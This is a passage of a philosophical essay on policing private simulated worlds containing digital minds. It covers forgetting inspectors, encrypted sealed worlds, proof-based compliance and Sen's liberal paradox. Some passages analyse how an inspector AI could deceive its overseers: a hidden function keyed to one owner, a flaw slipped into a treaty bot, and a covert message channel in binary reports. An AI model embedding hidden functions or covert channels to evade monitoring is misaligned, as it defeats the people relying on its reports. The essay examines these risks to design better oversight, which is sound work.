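2. Somewhere in the series of small replacements between them, the experience must change noticeably from one step to the next.
3. Engineers could install both versions of the part that differs and switch back and forth between them.
4. Her experience would then flip between red and green. But since the two versions work identically, she would calmly report that she was still looking at a red apple.
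5. It is very hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change, so the silicon system's experience probably isn't very different from hers.

The argument shows only that the experiences are similar, and only if the silicon system is conscious. That is enough to rule out agony in the digital mind if a human in the same state would be comfortable.

The strategy doesn't assume that everything that works like a human feels like one. A person made of antimatter might work exactly like an ordinary person, but nobody could gradually convert one into the other, because matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact. So the argument can't show how the antimatter person feels. If sceptics are right that no chip can do everything a neuron does, no digital mind passes the test.

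Most minds that people might want to design would fail the test anyway. It excludes systems made by ordinary machine learning, because their internal organisation is nothing like a brain's. It also excludes superintelligent minds with an inhuman design, and presumably dogs and mermaids. Faithful copies of human brains are the most likely to pass. The strategy could be relaxed to admit copies of some unusual people, such as savants with extraordinary memories, but owners would still be limited to human minds.

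This narrowness has some advantages for a private world. OldSteve, the mind designed to torment itself, probably doesn't match any normally functioning human, and if he did, the monitoring would detect his distress. Robo-Jeeves, the devoted butler, would probably fail too. But a contented concubine in a volcano might pass, because the strategy is about suffering and does not address servitude.

To protect a mind, the host has to shield it from painful events or change how it processes them, which again means limiting what an owner may do. The host cannot just remove the mind's capacity for pain, because the altered mind might no longer match a human. It also has to read the mind continuously. A record of what Ilse feels from moment to moment would reveal a good deal about her owner and nearly everything about her. The host could intrude less by having a program look for signs of suffering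 inside the world and keep no record, but somebody would have to check that the program was still running and that every mind in the world had a licence.

### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect a private computer without leaking anything legitimately private. The host would start a saved copy of the inspector, give it access to everything in the simulated world, and let it report only whether a crime is taking place. The inspector would then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that owners could check how it works. Bostrom and Shulman cite a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson and an earlier paper by Shulman.

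*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how countries that distrust one another could monitor a treaty. Each country contributes copies of minds it trusts to a joint team that watches for violations. The team lives inside a public program that protects it from tampering, and each member can raise the alarm independently. Everyone can read the messages, which are short so that nobody can hide a code in them. The host regularly returns the monitors to an earlier saved state, so they can't take military secrets home.

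Garfinkel, in *Tour Of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (2021), explains why such an inspector need not give up privacy for security. A police officer who searches a bag for a bomb sees everything else in it, while a sniffer dog reacts only to explosives. American courts have held that using a dog is not a "search" if the dog reports only unlawful things, is accurate enough and doesn't trespass. An inspector in a private world would report only unlawful things, but it would hardly meet the condition against trespassing, because it could enter every private world.

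Even an inspector that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false reports when nearly everyone is innocent. Suppose a host runs a million worlds and ten of them contain torture. The inspector finds all ten, but also wrongly reports one in every 10,000 of the others. That adds about 100 false reports, so only about 9 percent of the reports are correct. If human officials opened every reported world, they would expose about 100 innocent people. The host could first send in a second inspector of a different design, which would be unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

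Forgetting also makes some rules harder to enforce. An inspector who finds an owner burning Ilse with an iron doesn't need to remember earlier visits. But a limit of 24 hours of severe suffering in a lifetime requires someone to add up the hours, and a share-of-life rule requires a record of every bad year. Each inspector would have to leave the running total in a sealed file that the owner could not alter and that only the next inspector, not the host, could read.

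The inspector may be a moral patient too, so deleting it and its memory of a visit might amount to killing somebody. Shulman notes that on some views of personal identity, deleting a copy and restarting one from the night before is no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it. Over a third of philosophers surveyed about a machine that destroys a person and builds an identical copy elsewhere accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. A host could select inspectors who don't mind being deleted, but designing them not to mind would be engineered consent. An inspector with no feelings would avoid the problem, if it could still recognise suffering.

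#### Who checks the inspector?

Owners would have to trust that the inspector looks only for what it is supposed to, that the published version is the one that inspects their worlds, and that nobody has hidden another function in it. Garfinkel outlines a similar scheme for police surveillance, in which an independent body would test the software before use and keep measuring its false alarms. The police agency could also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could show that the agency was running the approved software without disclosing how that software identifies criminals.

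Publishing the code is less reassuring if the inspector is a trained AI. Anyone could copy and test it, but they might not understand how it works, just as Rodley's snooper doesn't understand the black box. Tests might never reveal a hidden function that responds to one owner's name.

Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar difficulty with "treaty bots", AIs that would enforce agreements between rivals. If both sides build the bot together, the more capable side may slip in a flaw that the other can't detect. They suggest that the less capable side should design the bot and the more capable side should check it. For private worlds, this would mean that if the host is more intelligent than the owners' advocates, the advocates should write the inspector and the host should check it for tricks. The arrangement fails if the less capable side can't build a good enough inspector.

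A dishonest inspector could still send messages through its reports. If it can answer only "violation" or "no violation" once a day, a year of reports could carry about 45 letters of text. But it would have to raise false alarms to do this, which the second inspector would soon notice.

### How often would an inspector have to look?

Daily inspections could miss years of torture in a world running at 1,000 times human speed. Its inhabitants would live through about 2.7 years between visits, so an owner could begin torturing someone just after one visit and stop before the next.

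| Speed of the world | Time the inhabitants live through between daily visits | Interval needed to leave them unwatched for only one hour of their time |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 day | 1 hour |
| 1,000 times faster | 2.7 years | 3.6 seconds |
| 1,000,000 times faster | about 2,700 years | 0.0036 seconds |

Random visits would not help much. In a simulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a full day of torture takes 86.4 seconds of outside time. An inspector that looks in at one random moment each day has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it.

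The simplest solution is to schedule visits by the world's own clock. The host could pause a world after each simulated day and restart it when the inspector had finished, and the inhabitants would not notice the interruption. A world running 1,000 times faster than the outside would need 1,000 visits per outside day, so the inspector would have to run fast too, and the owner could pay for the extra computing power. An owner could still torture someone for most of a simulated day between visits. To prevent this, the host would need continuous monitoring or an automatic stop.

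Alternatively, the inspector could check a record that the owner can't alter. This would also reveal victims whom the owner had deleted before the visit. But it couldn't protect anyone in time, and reading the record could itself cause harm. If the host had saved space by storing only the world's starting state and the owner's commands, the inspector would have to rerun the program to see what had happened. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If they are right, the rerun would put the victim through the torture again.

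### Computers outside the host's control

All of this assumes that the host can find the computer and read its data. An owner might never register private hardware, or might encrypt a world to keep the host from reading it.

Garfinkel is cautiously optimistic about checking known equipment. Physicists have proposed a way for a country to show that it is dismantling a real nuclear warhead without revealing the design, and similar methods might show that a computer is running only approved programs. Proving that something doesn't exist is much harder. A country can't easily prove that it has no forbidden material anywhere within its borders, and an owner who opens one computer for inspection could have another hidden elsewhere.

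Checking even a known computer remotely is difficult if its owner can open the case. Some processors can already sign a statement of which program they have loaded, which others can verify from a distance. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets a person with physical access to a server steal the signing keys using equipment that cost them less than $1,000. With those keys, an owner could run a torture chamber and sign a statement that the machine was running an approved program.

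If a private world needs a data centre, a host could deal with part of the problem by controlling the sale of powerful chips and looking for buildings that use a lot of electricity. But if a conscious mind can run on a home computer, the host would have to search homes, and Bostrom and Shulman's demand to govern all capable hardware would mean governing nearly everything with a processor.

### What would owners lose?

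Garfinkel (2018), in *The Future of Surveillance*, warns that too much surveillance can lead to authoritarian government and too little to catastrophe. The forgetting inspector seems to avoid both, but it protects only information that the host has decided not to collect. Garfinkel's 2021 report points out that privacy-preserving surveillance helps to enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones. It could even make an unjust law worse, because without such surveillance people can often break such a law safely in private.

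Shulman described this danger in 2010. A government staffed by copies of one loyal mind could assign an observer to every resident, either to uphold a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom and Shulman list laws that might have to apply inside computers, including minimum wages and prohibitions on gambling, prostitution and drugs. Some of these, such as minimum wages, would protect created minds, but others would bring back the interference in people's lives that private worlds were meant to end.

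Voluntary inspection might not stay limited. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* notes that more than 21 million American drivers already share driving data with their insurers for discounts of up to 40 percent. If most owners accepted an inspector so that their neighbours would visit and trade with them, the few who refused would seem to be hiding something, even if they only wanted to be left alone.

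It would be fairer for inspection to depend on who else lives in the world. An owner who lives alone, or only with characters too simple to feel anything, can't abuse anybody there. The host would only have to check that no minds complex enough to feel were running, without looking at what the owner did. Anyone who wanted created minds for company would have to accept an inspector, much as foster parents accept home visits. The owner's privacy is a good reason to keep outsiders out of the owner's own life, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of the created minds' lives. Created minds have a claim to privacy too, which is another reason for the inspector to forget each inspection.

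This arrangement would not enforce the rule against weapons, because an owner living alone could still design a pathogen. The host could enforce that rule by checking what leaves the world, but searching an advocate's goals for hostile plans would also expose most of the owner's wishes. The arrangement would also be hard to apply to owners whose imagined people might be conscious, because the inspector would have to look inside the owners' minds.

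I think inspecting worlds with created minds to protect them is worth the intrusion if the inspector can report only a few grave offences, such as torture and imprisonment. Without inspection, a victim might have no way to reach anyone for what feels like thousands of years. But the same inspector would visit every inhabited world, so a host that added heresy to the list of offences could identify every heretic in those worlds within a day.

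## What if a world is encrypted so that nobody can look in?

An owner could shut out inspectors without hiding any hardware by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The host would run the world but see only meaningless numbers.

*Secure homes for digital people* proposes encryption to protect digital minds, because whoever controls the hardware could otherwise copy a person's code and run it many times over in horrible conditions. Each person would live in an encrypted home, control everything they see and hear, and be able to pause themselves whenever they liked. But in a private world the owner would be in charge instead of the resident, so the encryption that kept out a cruel host would also stop rescuers from reaching the owner's prisoners.

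### Adding numbers without reading them

In a toy version, adapted from the scheme in Wegloop and Vach's *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, the owner picks a secret key, say 101, and encrypts a number by adding some multiple of 101 to it.

1. The owner turns 3 into 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and 4 into 4 + 5 × 101 = 509.
2. The host receives 710 and 509, adds them, and returns 1,219.
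3. The owner divides 1,219 by 101 and keeps the remainder, which is 7.

The host has added 3 and 4 without learning either number or the answer. The host can also multiply them, since 710 times 509 is 361,390, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by the key. The key only has to be comfortably larger than any of the hidden numbers or answers.

This version is easy to break. Anyone who found out that 710 stands for 3 could subtract the 3 and factor the remaining 707 into 7 × 101. Secure schemes also mix in small random errors, which grow as the computation goes on and would eventually make the answer unrecoverable. In 2009, the computer scientist Craig Gentry found a way to repeatedly reduce these errors without decrypting anything, which made the first fully homomorphic scheme possible.

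"Fully" means that the host can run any program. Computers store everything as ones and zeros. Multiplying two of these digits gives 1 only if both are 1, and subtracting a digit from 1 flips it. Engineers can build every digital circuit from these two operations, so in principle a host could run a whole simulated city this way.

Kun says in *Frequently asked questions about FHE* that a service using fully homomorphic encryption cannot see a customer's query without cracking the cryptography. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada compares the encrypted data to a locked box with built-in gloves that let people handle the contents without seeing them. The host would still know how much memory a world used and which operations it was performing. Even this information would reveal little if the owner encrypted a simulated general-purpose processor, because the host would repeat the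 same step over and over. But encryption doesn't stop the host from switching a world off, copying it, or restarting it from an earlier state.

Running a world under encryption takes much more memory and computation. In a scheme that Mui (2025) describes in *Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials*, encrypting one number begins with a random polynomial of up to 65,536 terms, with coefficients up to 300 digits long. A polynomial that large takes up about 8 megabytes, a million times as much as an ordinary 8-byte number, although practical systems save space by packing thousands of numbers into one polynomial. Encrypted programs also commonly run between a thousand and a million times slower on ordinary processors. Engineers are trying to reduce this slowdown, for instance by redesigning graphics chips, the subject of *FHECore* (2026). *Secure homes for digital people* guesses that the slowdown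 will settle at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

If encryption multiplies the computing power a mind needs by 1,000, hardware that could run a city of 10,000 people could run only ten encrypted minds. That gives some protection against the worst abuses, since an owner who wanted to torture a million copies of somebody would need enough computing power to run a billion unencrypted minds. The protection will shrink if encryption comes to require less computing power.

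### Would a sealed mind be conscious?

In *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Aaronson recalls that his student Andy Drucker raised this question a couple of years after Gentry's discovery. Drucker imagined a computer that runs an encrypted human brain while the only key is in another galaxy. Aaronson also retells a later story that he credits to the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has encrypted emails but no key. The scheme lets anyone encrypt new data, so she uploads her brain, encrypts the upload, and has it read the emails from inside the encryption. The encrypted Alice seems to read them in plain English, but she can't report their contents unless somebody cracks the code.

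In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, argues that such a mind is probably conscious. The main steps are:

1. A program running on a digital computer can be conscious.
2. Homomorphic encryption can be secure against any computer that the laws of physics allow.
3. Encrypting a conscious program leaves it conscious, at least while the key is next to the machine.
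4. Moving the key one centimetre further away makes no difference. By repeating this, someone could move it a light year away, and the mind would still be conscious.
5. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either.

For the third step, Taylor imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers and decrypts only their finished work, hoping to get the work without anyone experiencing doing it. The workers might even write papers about consciousness. It would be odd if encryption alone let the company get all the products of conscious thought without any consciousness. The fifth step rests on the idea that what someone feels now can't depend on an event a light year away that they can't detect.

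If this conclusion is right, a sealed mind knows what it is experiencing, but nobody else could work this out in a feasible time, even from a complete physical description of the computer. Taylor considers three explanations: some facts about minds may be infeasible to work out even from a complete description of reality, reality may have more computing power than physics reveals, or it may contain information that physics leaves out. Taylor leans towards the last two, either of which would make strict physicalism false. A commenter, J Bostock, found the first most natural, seeing no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should make its contents easy to compute. That seems right, because physicalists hold that the physical facts settle the mental ones, and this can be true even if nobody can do the calculation.

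A host doesn't need to settle that dispute, because only the five steps matter to the host. Someone who thinks that only living things can be conscious will reject the first step. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Aaronson's post, accepts that programs can have experiences but denies that encrypted Alice has any, except perhaps if she knows the key. On Kosoy's theory, a program is running only if a different output from it would have changed physical history, and in Alice's case this is judged by what she knows. Without the key, she can't connect anything she might do with the machine's states, which look random to her. But it would be strange if whether a prisoner feels a hot iron could depend on whether she has memorised the key.

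#### One computation, two experiences

Wegloop and Vach use the same technology to argue that no program can reproduce a human being's experience. They rely on the fact that one encrypted message can have two meanings. In their toy scheme, the number 10 decrypts to 1 with the key 3, because 10 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and to 0 with the key 5. They also show how to take any two texts of the same length and build an encrypted file that decrypts to one or the other, depending on the key.

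Suppose a program perfectly imitates how a person reacts to a video. Its input is an encrypted file that one key decrypts to a video of someone asking "What is your name?" and another key decrypts to a video of a cat playing with yarn. The computer processes the encrypted file once. The first key decrypts the output to the person's reply to the question, and the second decrypts it to their reaction to the cat. If behaving like a person guarantees having that person's experience, this single computation must be both the experience of hearing the question and the experience of watching the cat. Wegloop and Vach consider this a contradiction, so they reject the premise that behaving like a person guarantees having that person's experience.

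The obvious reply is that the computation produces both experiences. Wegloop and Vach object that if a process has every experience that someone could interpret it as simulating, then a shaken box of sand has countless experiences too, because some selection of its grains will happen to match the input and output of a simulated person.

But the two cases differ. A number such as 10 holds two remainders at once, and every addition or multiplication changes both correctly. If somebody had filmed a dog instead of a cat, the second output would have changed to match. The computer is running two programs packed into one set of numbers, so two experiences would not be surprising. The sand matches a single run, only because somebody chose the grains to fit the answer, and it would not match if the video were different. So the argument doesn't refute the view that programs can have human experiences,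 but it does show that one sealed computation could contain two populations.

Wegloop and Vach's own conclusion wouldn't reassure a host anyway. They accept that simulated people may be conscious, but not in the way their behaviour suggests, so simulating a happy person might be morally equivalent to simulating a suffering one. If so, a host couldn't learn anything about suffering by watching even an unencrypted world. They advise caution and suggest that it may sometimes be best to treat simulated people as if they felt what they appear to feel.

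### May a host shut down a sealed world?

Tamsin Leake, who wrote *everything is okay*, raised the moral question in a post about a superintelligence that finds an alien civilisation living entirely inside a homomorphically encrypted computation. Without the key, which is nowhere to be found, it can't tell whether the civilisation is flourishing or full of horrors.

One reader would destroy an encrypted world, arguing that encryption wastes so much computing power that the same hardware could support far more happy people without it. Even the best encrypted world would therefore be much worse than what could replace it, and the worst might be unimaginably bad.

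The same reader argued that secrecy is evidence against a civilisation. One that can encrypt itself can probably also prove something about what goes on inside. The most decent civilisations will do so, because they have nothing to fear. Those that stay silent will then look worse on average, which gives the next most decent a reason to offer proof too, and so on. Economists make the same argument about sellers who could cheaply prove the quality of their goods but don't.

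The argument also applies to private worlds. Suppose a host has five sealed worlds, which would deserve grades of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100 if anyone could see them. The host allots computing power according to each world's grade. It gives any world without proof of its grade the average grade of all such worlds.

| Round | Silent worlds | Their average | Worlds that gain by offering proof |
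|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 2 | 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | None |

Only the worst world stays silent, so the host knows what it is without looking inside.

This depends on proofs placing little burden on owners. Suppose that offering one lowers an owner's payoff by 25 points, through the computing power it uses or the privacy it gives up. The owner of the 90-point world still offers a proof. The owner of the 70-point world then does too, because that leaves 45 points, compared with the average of 40 for the worlds still sealed. But the owner of the 50-point world would get 25 by offering a proof and can get 30 by staying silent. Three worlds remain sealed, and a host that shut them all down would destroy a middling world along with the terrible one.

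The argument also assumes that civilisations have roughly similar values, as Tamsin objected. A world of hermits who fast and sleep on stone might deserve a score of 90 by its own standard but get 10 from a host that measures comfort, so its silence would mean only that it expected an unfair grade.

Tamsin's other objection is more serious for private worlds. In the argument, a civilisation's silence counts as its people's choice, but they may have had no say in it. The owner of a private world decides what to disclose, and Ilse the weaver may not know that anyone outside exists. Deleting her because the owner is silent would be terrible, even though that silence may be good evidence that she is suffering. If nobody has the key, nobody inside can send an answer that the host could read, so their silence isn't a refusal.

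#### The case for leaving them alone

Tamsin answered the first reader's point about efficiency by saying that "killing people is bad". In Tamsin's view, people who already exist matter more than people who might replace them, and they may want to go on existing. Tamsin would accept a reasonable amount of wasted computing power for their sake.

Another reader went further and called the position "cosmic libertarianism". This reader argued that a civilisation would seal itself in only to defend itself, perhaps against outsiders who exterminate anyone whose balance of pleasure and pain falls short, and that it has a right to be left alone unless there is a war. The reader would allow outsiders to intervene if they were certain that the civilisation was causing enormous suffering for sadistic pleasure, but would regard intervention as a declaration of war and would negotiate first if possible.

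This reader supported the view with a thought experiment. Suppose physicists discover that every black hole contains a universe, that ours is inside one too, and that people can destroy black holes. Many have concluded that a typical universe contains far more pain than pleasure. If that justifies destroying the black holes, then beings in the universe outside ours would be equally justified in destroying us, since they can't see inside ours either. The reader concluded that such a morality would allow no one to live.

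Tamsin said that people should probably extinguish black holes if they had no other way to ensure that what happened inside was ethical. Tamsin values self-determination highly, but not enough to accept unlimited suffering for it, and thinks that overriding a whole society is easier to justify when it oppresses its own members. The other reader replied that anything short of incredibly high standards was insane and dangerous, because they were talking about genocide.

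The libertarian case is strong for a civilisation that sealed itself in by common consent, but weak for a private world with created minds. The right to be left alone belongs to each resident, and an owner who seals the others in makes that choice for them. The reader's warning about standards still applies to both cases. A guess about what sealed worlds are usually like is not enough to justify killing everyone in a particular one.

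Someone also asked Tamsin about a computation that decrypts to happy people with one key and depressed people with another. Tamsin doubted that anything could convert so simply into either, but did not know what to think if it could. Tamsin suggested destroying such computations "just to be safe". Wegloop and Vach's scheme, though insecure, shows that someone could build such a computation on purpose. If it contains both populations, destroying it to spare the depressed people would also kill the happy ones.

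#### Pausing the world or sending help

A host could pause a sealed world, as it might pause people who leave one, and store the encrypted data until the owner cooperates. This is gentler than deletion, and the host can undo it if it proves to be a mistake. The pause would also stop an owner who lived inside, so the host would have to deliver its demand first.

The host might also send someone in, as Alice did with her emails. One reader suggested wrapping the computation in a larger one that includes an encrypted copy of a trusted AI. That copy could read everything in the world and stop any torture without the host learning what it found. Tamsin was satisfied with this solution, if the encryption allows it. Ben Livengood, a commenter, first thought that anyone able to continue an encrypted computation could also encrypt new data into it, but later found that this seems to depend on the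 scheme. An owner with something to hide would choose a scheme that prevents others from adding data.

A host could insist on a scheme that lets the guardian in. But a malicious host could use the same route to send in a torturer, so the encryption would no longer protect digital people from whoever runs the hardware. *Secure homes for digital people* describes a way to block that route, using a small, heavily protected controller that continues only from states it has signed. This protects the resident from the host, but it also prevents the host from helping anyone the owner is abusing.

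### What could a proof certify?

Ideally, owners would give zero-knowledge proofs that they obey the rules. These proofs would reveal nothing else about their worlds. For example, suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a woman wants to prove to him that they are different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So 20 correct answers would convince him that the balls differ, without telling him which one is red.

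Because the host does the computing for an encrypted world, it could run the test itself:

1. The host and the owner agree on a test, for example a program that reads the state of every mind and returns 1 if none has spent more than 24 hours in severe distress.
2. The host runs the test on the encrypted world and gets an encrypted answer.
3. The owner decrypts the answer, announces it, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the announcement is true.

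In the toy scheme, this would be like proving that 1,219 stands for 7 without revealing the key, 101. The owner can't lie about the result, and the host learns only whether the world passed. The owner can refuse to answer, but here a refusal would strongly suggest that the world had failed, since answering takes little effort and reveals nothing else.

The test requires a list of the places where the world stores its minds, and an owner could leave the dungeon off that list. No general method can examine an arbitrary program and find every mind in it. So the host would also require proof that the world runs on an approved program that can hold minds only in a fixed set of places. The owner could then prove, for example, that the world contains exactly 90 minds, that each has a licensed design, or that each has had its yearly offer to leave.

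None of this proves that nobody is suffering. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result, but somebody has to decide that the calculation measures suffering. If the test checks a number labelled "distress", an owner could order minds built to feel agony while the number stays at zero, and the proof would still be valid. Better cryptography can't fix this, because nobody yet knows what to measure, which is also the problem with the sensor that would make owners perceive suffering. People who disagree about what to measure will also disagree about what the proof has shown. Wegloop and Vach, for instance, would doubt that any test based on human behaviour tracks what a simulated person feels.

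### Refuse, require proof or tolerate

Unlike the superintelligence in Tamsin's story, the host of a private world can set its terms before the world begins. Refusing to run a sealed world that doesn't exist yet kills nobody, so it is much easier to defend than a shutdown, and the host doesn't need to guess what the world would have been like. The drawback is that refusal leaves digital people exposed if the host later becomes cruel or somebody cruel takes it over, because every mind it runs will be readable.

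Requiring proof would keep most of that protection, but only for rules that someone can write as a calculation. It works well for limits on numbers, designs and exits. For suffering, a proof is only as reliable as the agreed test, which at first may work only for close copies of human brains. A host could therefore accept sealed worlds where every resident is such a copy and refuse worlds with other kinds of residents, such as mermaids.

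Toleration would respect owners most, but a mistake could be worse than under either of the other policies, because torture in a sealed world might go on for as long as the hardware lasts. Toleration is reasonable for an owner who lives alone, since a proof that the program holds only one mind would show that nobody else needs protection. Such an owner could even destroy the key, but an owner whose world contains created minds should not be allowed to, because nobody could then answer the host's test. The host would face Tamsin's choice between leaving the residents to whatever is happening and switching them off.

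## Who should write the rules, and how much should outsiders' objections count?

In the discussion of ELYSIUM, Roko came to think that "haggling over what kind of universal rights" people have in one another's utopias was a more likely problem than vendettas. Roko compares this to video games, saying that a few people with a lot of leverage insist on "diverse" characters in every game because they want to affect the entire universe. Roko thinks negotiators could turn most conflicts into a simpler argument about how to divide resources, but has no satisfactory answer for the remaining conflicts.

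Disputes over resources are easier to settle because people can divide resources. But someone who wants a stranger's world to be different will not be satisfied with a larger world of their own. A host might try to settle such demands by letting each owner decide about their own world and making any change that everybody prefers, but these two modest principles can conflict.

### Prude and Lewd

The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. Whether a person sleeps on their back or their belly is that person's business, even if most of the community is "nosey enough" to have a view. Sen turned this complaint into a very weak requirement that at least two people each have the final say on at least one matter. He proved that even this requirement can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that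 if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too.

Sen's example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A version for private worlds might involve a simulation of Roman gladiator fights in which the gladiators feel nothing. It can run in Prude's world, in Lewd's world or nowhere. Prude finds it disgusting, but would rather watch it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy it, but would be even happier if Prude had to watch it and perhaps came to like it.

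| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nowhere | Prude's world | Lewd's world |
| Lewd | Prude's world | Lewd's world | Nowhere |

The host tries to rank the three outcomes:

1. What runs in Prude's world is Prude's decision, and he would rather not have the fights. So "nowhere" beats "Prude's world".
2. What runs in Lewd's world is Lewd's decision, and she wants the fights. So "Lewd's world" beats "nowhere".
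3. Both of them prefer "Prude's world" to "Lewd's world", so it beats "Lewd's world".

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome the host picks, another is better by the host's own principles. More generally, Sen's theorem shows that no method of combining people's preferences can always avoid such cycles if it must also handle every possible set of preferences, let two people make one decision each, and respect unanimous wishes.

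Giving people control over completely separate places, as Roko recommends, doesn't solve the problem. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard gave an example about neighbours painting their houses, which also applies to the skies of two private worlds. Alice loves blue and hates red, while Bob loves green and hates yellow. They also hate each other, so each would accept an ugly sky if the other had to have one too. If they choose separately, Alice gets blue and Bob gets green, but both would have preferred a red sky for Alice and a yellow one for Bob.

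### Ways out of the cycle

The simplest solution is to discount preferences about other people's affairs. Craven (1982) points out that a liberal person would want this anyway. A liberal Prude may dislike Lewd's fights, but he doesn't think his dislike should affect what she does, so he withdraws his preference for "nowhere" over "Lewd's world". He must also withdraw his preference for "Prude's world" over "Lewd's world". Otherwise, because he prefers "nowhere" to "Prude's world", he would still by implication prefer "nowhere" to "Lewd's world". Now only Lewd prefers "Prude's world" to "Lewd's world", so the Pareto principle no longer applies, and the fights run in Lewd's world.

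Craven adds that one liberal bystander would be enough to prevent Sen's cycle, because a preference that the bystander refuses to support isn't unanimous. Billions of owners would surely include one such person, so a host that acted only on unanimous wishes would rarely face the cycle. But two neighbours can still make a private deal without anyone else's support.

Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, sees nothing illiberal in such a deal. Prude promises to run the fights if Lewd promises not to, and both are happier. Liberals have always accepted that free people will make some silly agreements. A reader, dsquared, replied that somebody has to enforce the agreement. If Lewd breaks it, the state must penalise her for what she does in private. In dsquared's view, a liberal state should refuse to enforce some contracts, such as those paying drug addicts to be sterilised, so the law can't avoid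 making value judgements.

Enforcing such deals would be especially intrusive in private worlds. Both parties have a reason to cheat, since Lewd would like to run a second copy in secret and Prude would like to switch off his own. The host would have to inspect two worlds where nobody can get hurt and which it would otherwise leave alone. Enforceable deals would also reward bluffing, because an owner could announce plans for a revolting simulation to get Prude to pay to stop it. A host could avoid most of these problems by letting owners make such promises but not enforcing them. People can trade only their own rights, so if the gladiators could feel, a contract between Prude and Lewd would not settle what anyone may do to them.

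The remaining option is to limit the Pareto principle. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argued that personal liberty and unanimous preference should each give way to some extent, depending on what is at stake. Lewd's claim to decide about her world rests on its being hers, not on her caring more than Prude does. Comparing how much each of them gains or loses therefore doesn't help here, although Sen thinks such comparisons make other impossibility results, including Arrow's, less troubling. Sen would also consult people's political values. Prude might want the fights stopped and still believe that nobody should have the power to stop them. Prude's own values would then give the host authority to leave Lewd alone.

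Rights can also come from a constitution that everyone accepts. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) finds that a similar paradox can still arise, but that it will be rare and people will lose little by it if the drafters chose the right actions to protect. Zamora Bonilla describes a 2019 proof by Chung that this kind of paradox can persist even when people understand the options differently, such as when Prude sees something as filth and Lewd sees it as history.

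Discounting seems the best of these for private worlds. Prude and Lewd miss an outcome they would both have preferred, but they lose only the satisfaction of interfering with each other.

### Which objections should still count?

A host that discounted every preference about other people's worlds would also ignore objections to torture. If the gladiators can feel, the fights are no longer just Lewd's business, and an outsider who objects is speaking up for the gladiators. The objection is then more like a witness's report than a vote. It matters because it identifies a real victim, so one outsider is enough, and the disgust of ten billion others adds nothing. The gladiators have the same claim to protection even if nobody outside ever hears of them.

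A host could ask objectors whether they would drop the complaint if they learned that the characters felt nothing. Prude would not, so the host can discount his objection. Most people would also keep objecting to a simulation of child abuse with no sentient children in it. The uncomfortable consequence is that the host would have to discount their objection too, unless they could show that the simulation endangered or wronged somebody real.

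Objectors would soon learn to claim that a world's characters might be conscious. Prude has a strong incentive to say this about the gladiators, and no one can prove that they aren't. The host could avoid such disputes by setting one standard for possible sentience in advance and applying it to every world, whether or not anybody had complained.

Some objections are harder to classify. An outsider may object on behalf of Robo-Jeeves, the devoted butler, who says he has never been happier. Whether he is a victim depends on the dispute about designed servants, and discounting the outsider's objection won't resolve that dispute. Steve may also object to a contented replica of himself who spends his days betraying everything Steve believes in. The replica isn't suffering, but Steve's objection isn't nosy and should still count, because the owner used Steve's own mind as the model.

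Outsiders can also be distressed by what they imagine is going on. But if their distress counted as harm to others, the most easily upset people would gain control over everyone else's world, and the harm principle would protect hardly anything.

### Where could the rules get their authority?

A vote among owners is the most familiar method, but it leaves out the minds who most need the rules. Including them would not be enough if every vote counted equally. Suppose 60 owners would each gain 1 point of satisfaction from a rule allowing realistic plagues, and 40 created minds would each lose 10. The owners would win 60 votes to 40, although they would gain 60 points in total and the minds would lose 400. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that a vote produces the greatest total satisfaction if the weight of each person's vote is proportional to their stake. With those weights,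 the minds would win 400 to 60.

Designed minds make stakes very hard to measure, though. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds with superhumanly strong preferences. An owner could order such minds in bulk to win a weighted vote. They also explain that a being's choices show only how much it wants one thing compared with another, so comparing two beings requires a further assumption. One approach is to weight everybody's preferences equally, but that might give a digital thermostat as much say as a person.

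#### Negotiation by AIs

Roko suggested that the rules might come from an AI-assisted negotiation. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to be very good at enforcing agreements, but are less sure how much it would help people reach them. AI could correct bias and bad reasoning, but Sen's cycle does not come from a mistake it could fix. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) finds the same conflict when two people rate a model's possible answers about whether a political party is fascist.

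Bargaining also favours people who lose little by walking away. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weighting people's interests by their bargaining power comes close to "might makes right", and gives no guidance to negotiators who want to help weaker parties for those parties' own sake. A mind that does not exist yet has no bargaining power, so its protection would depend on how many owners cared about it and what they were willing to give up.

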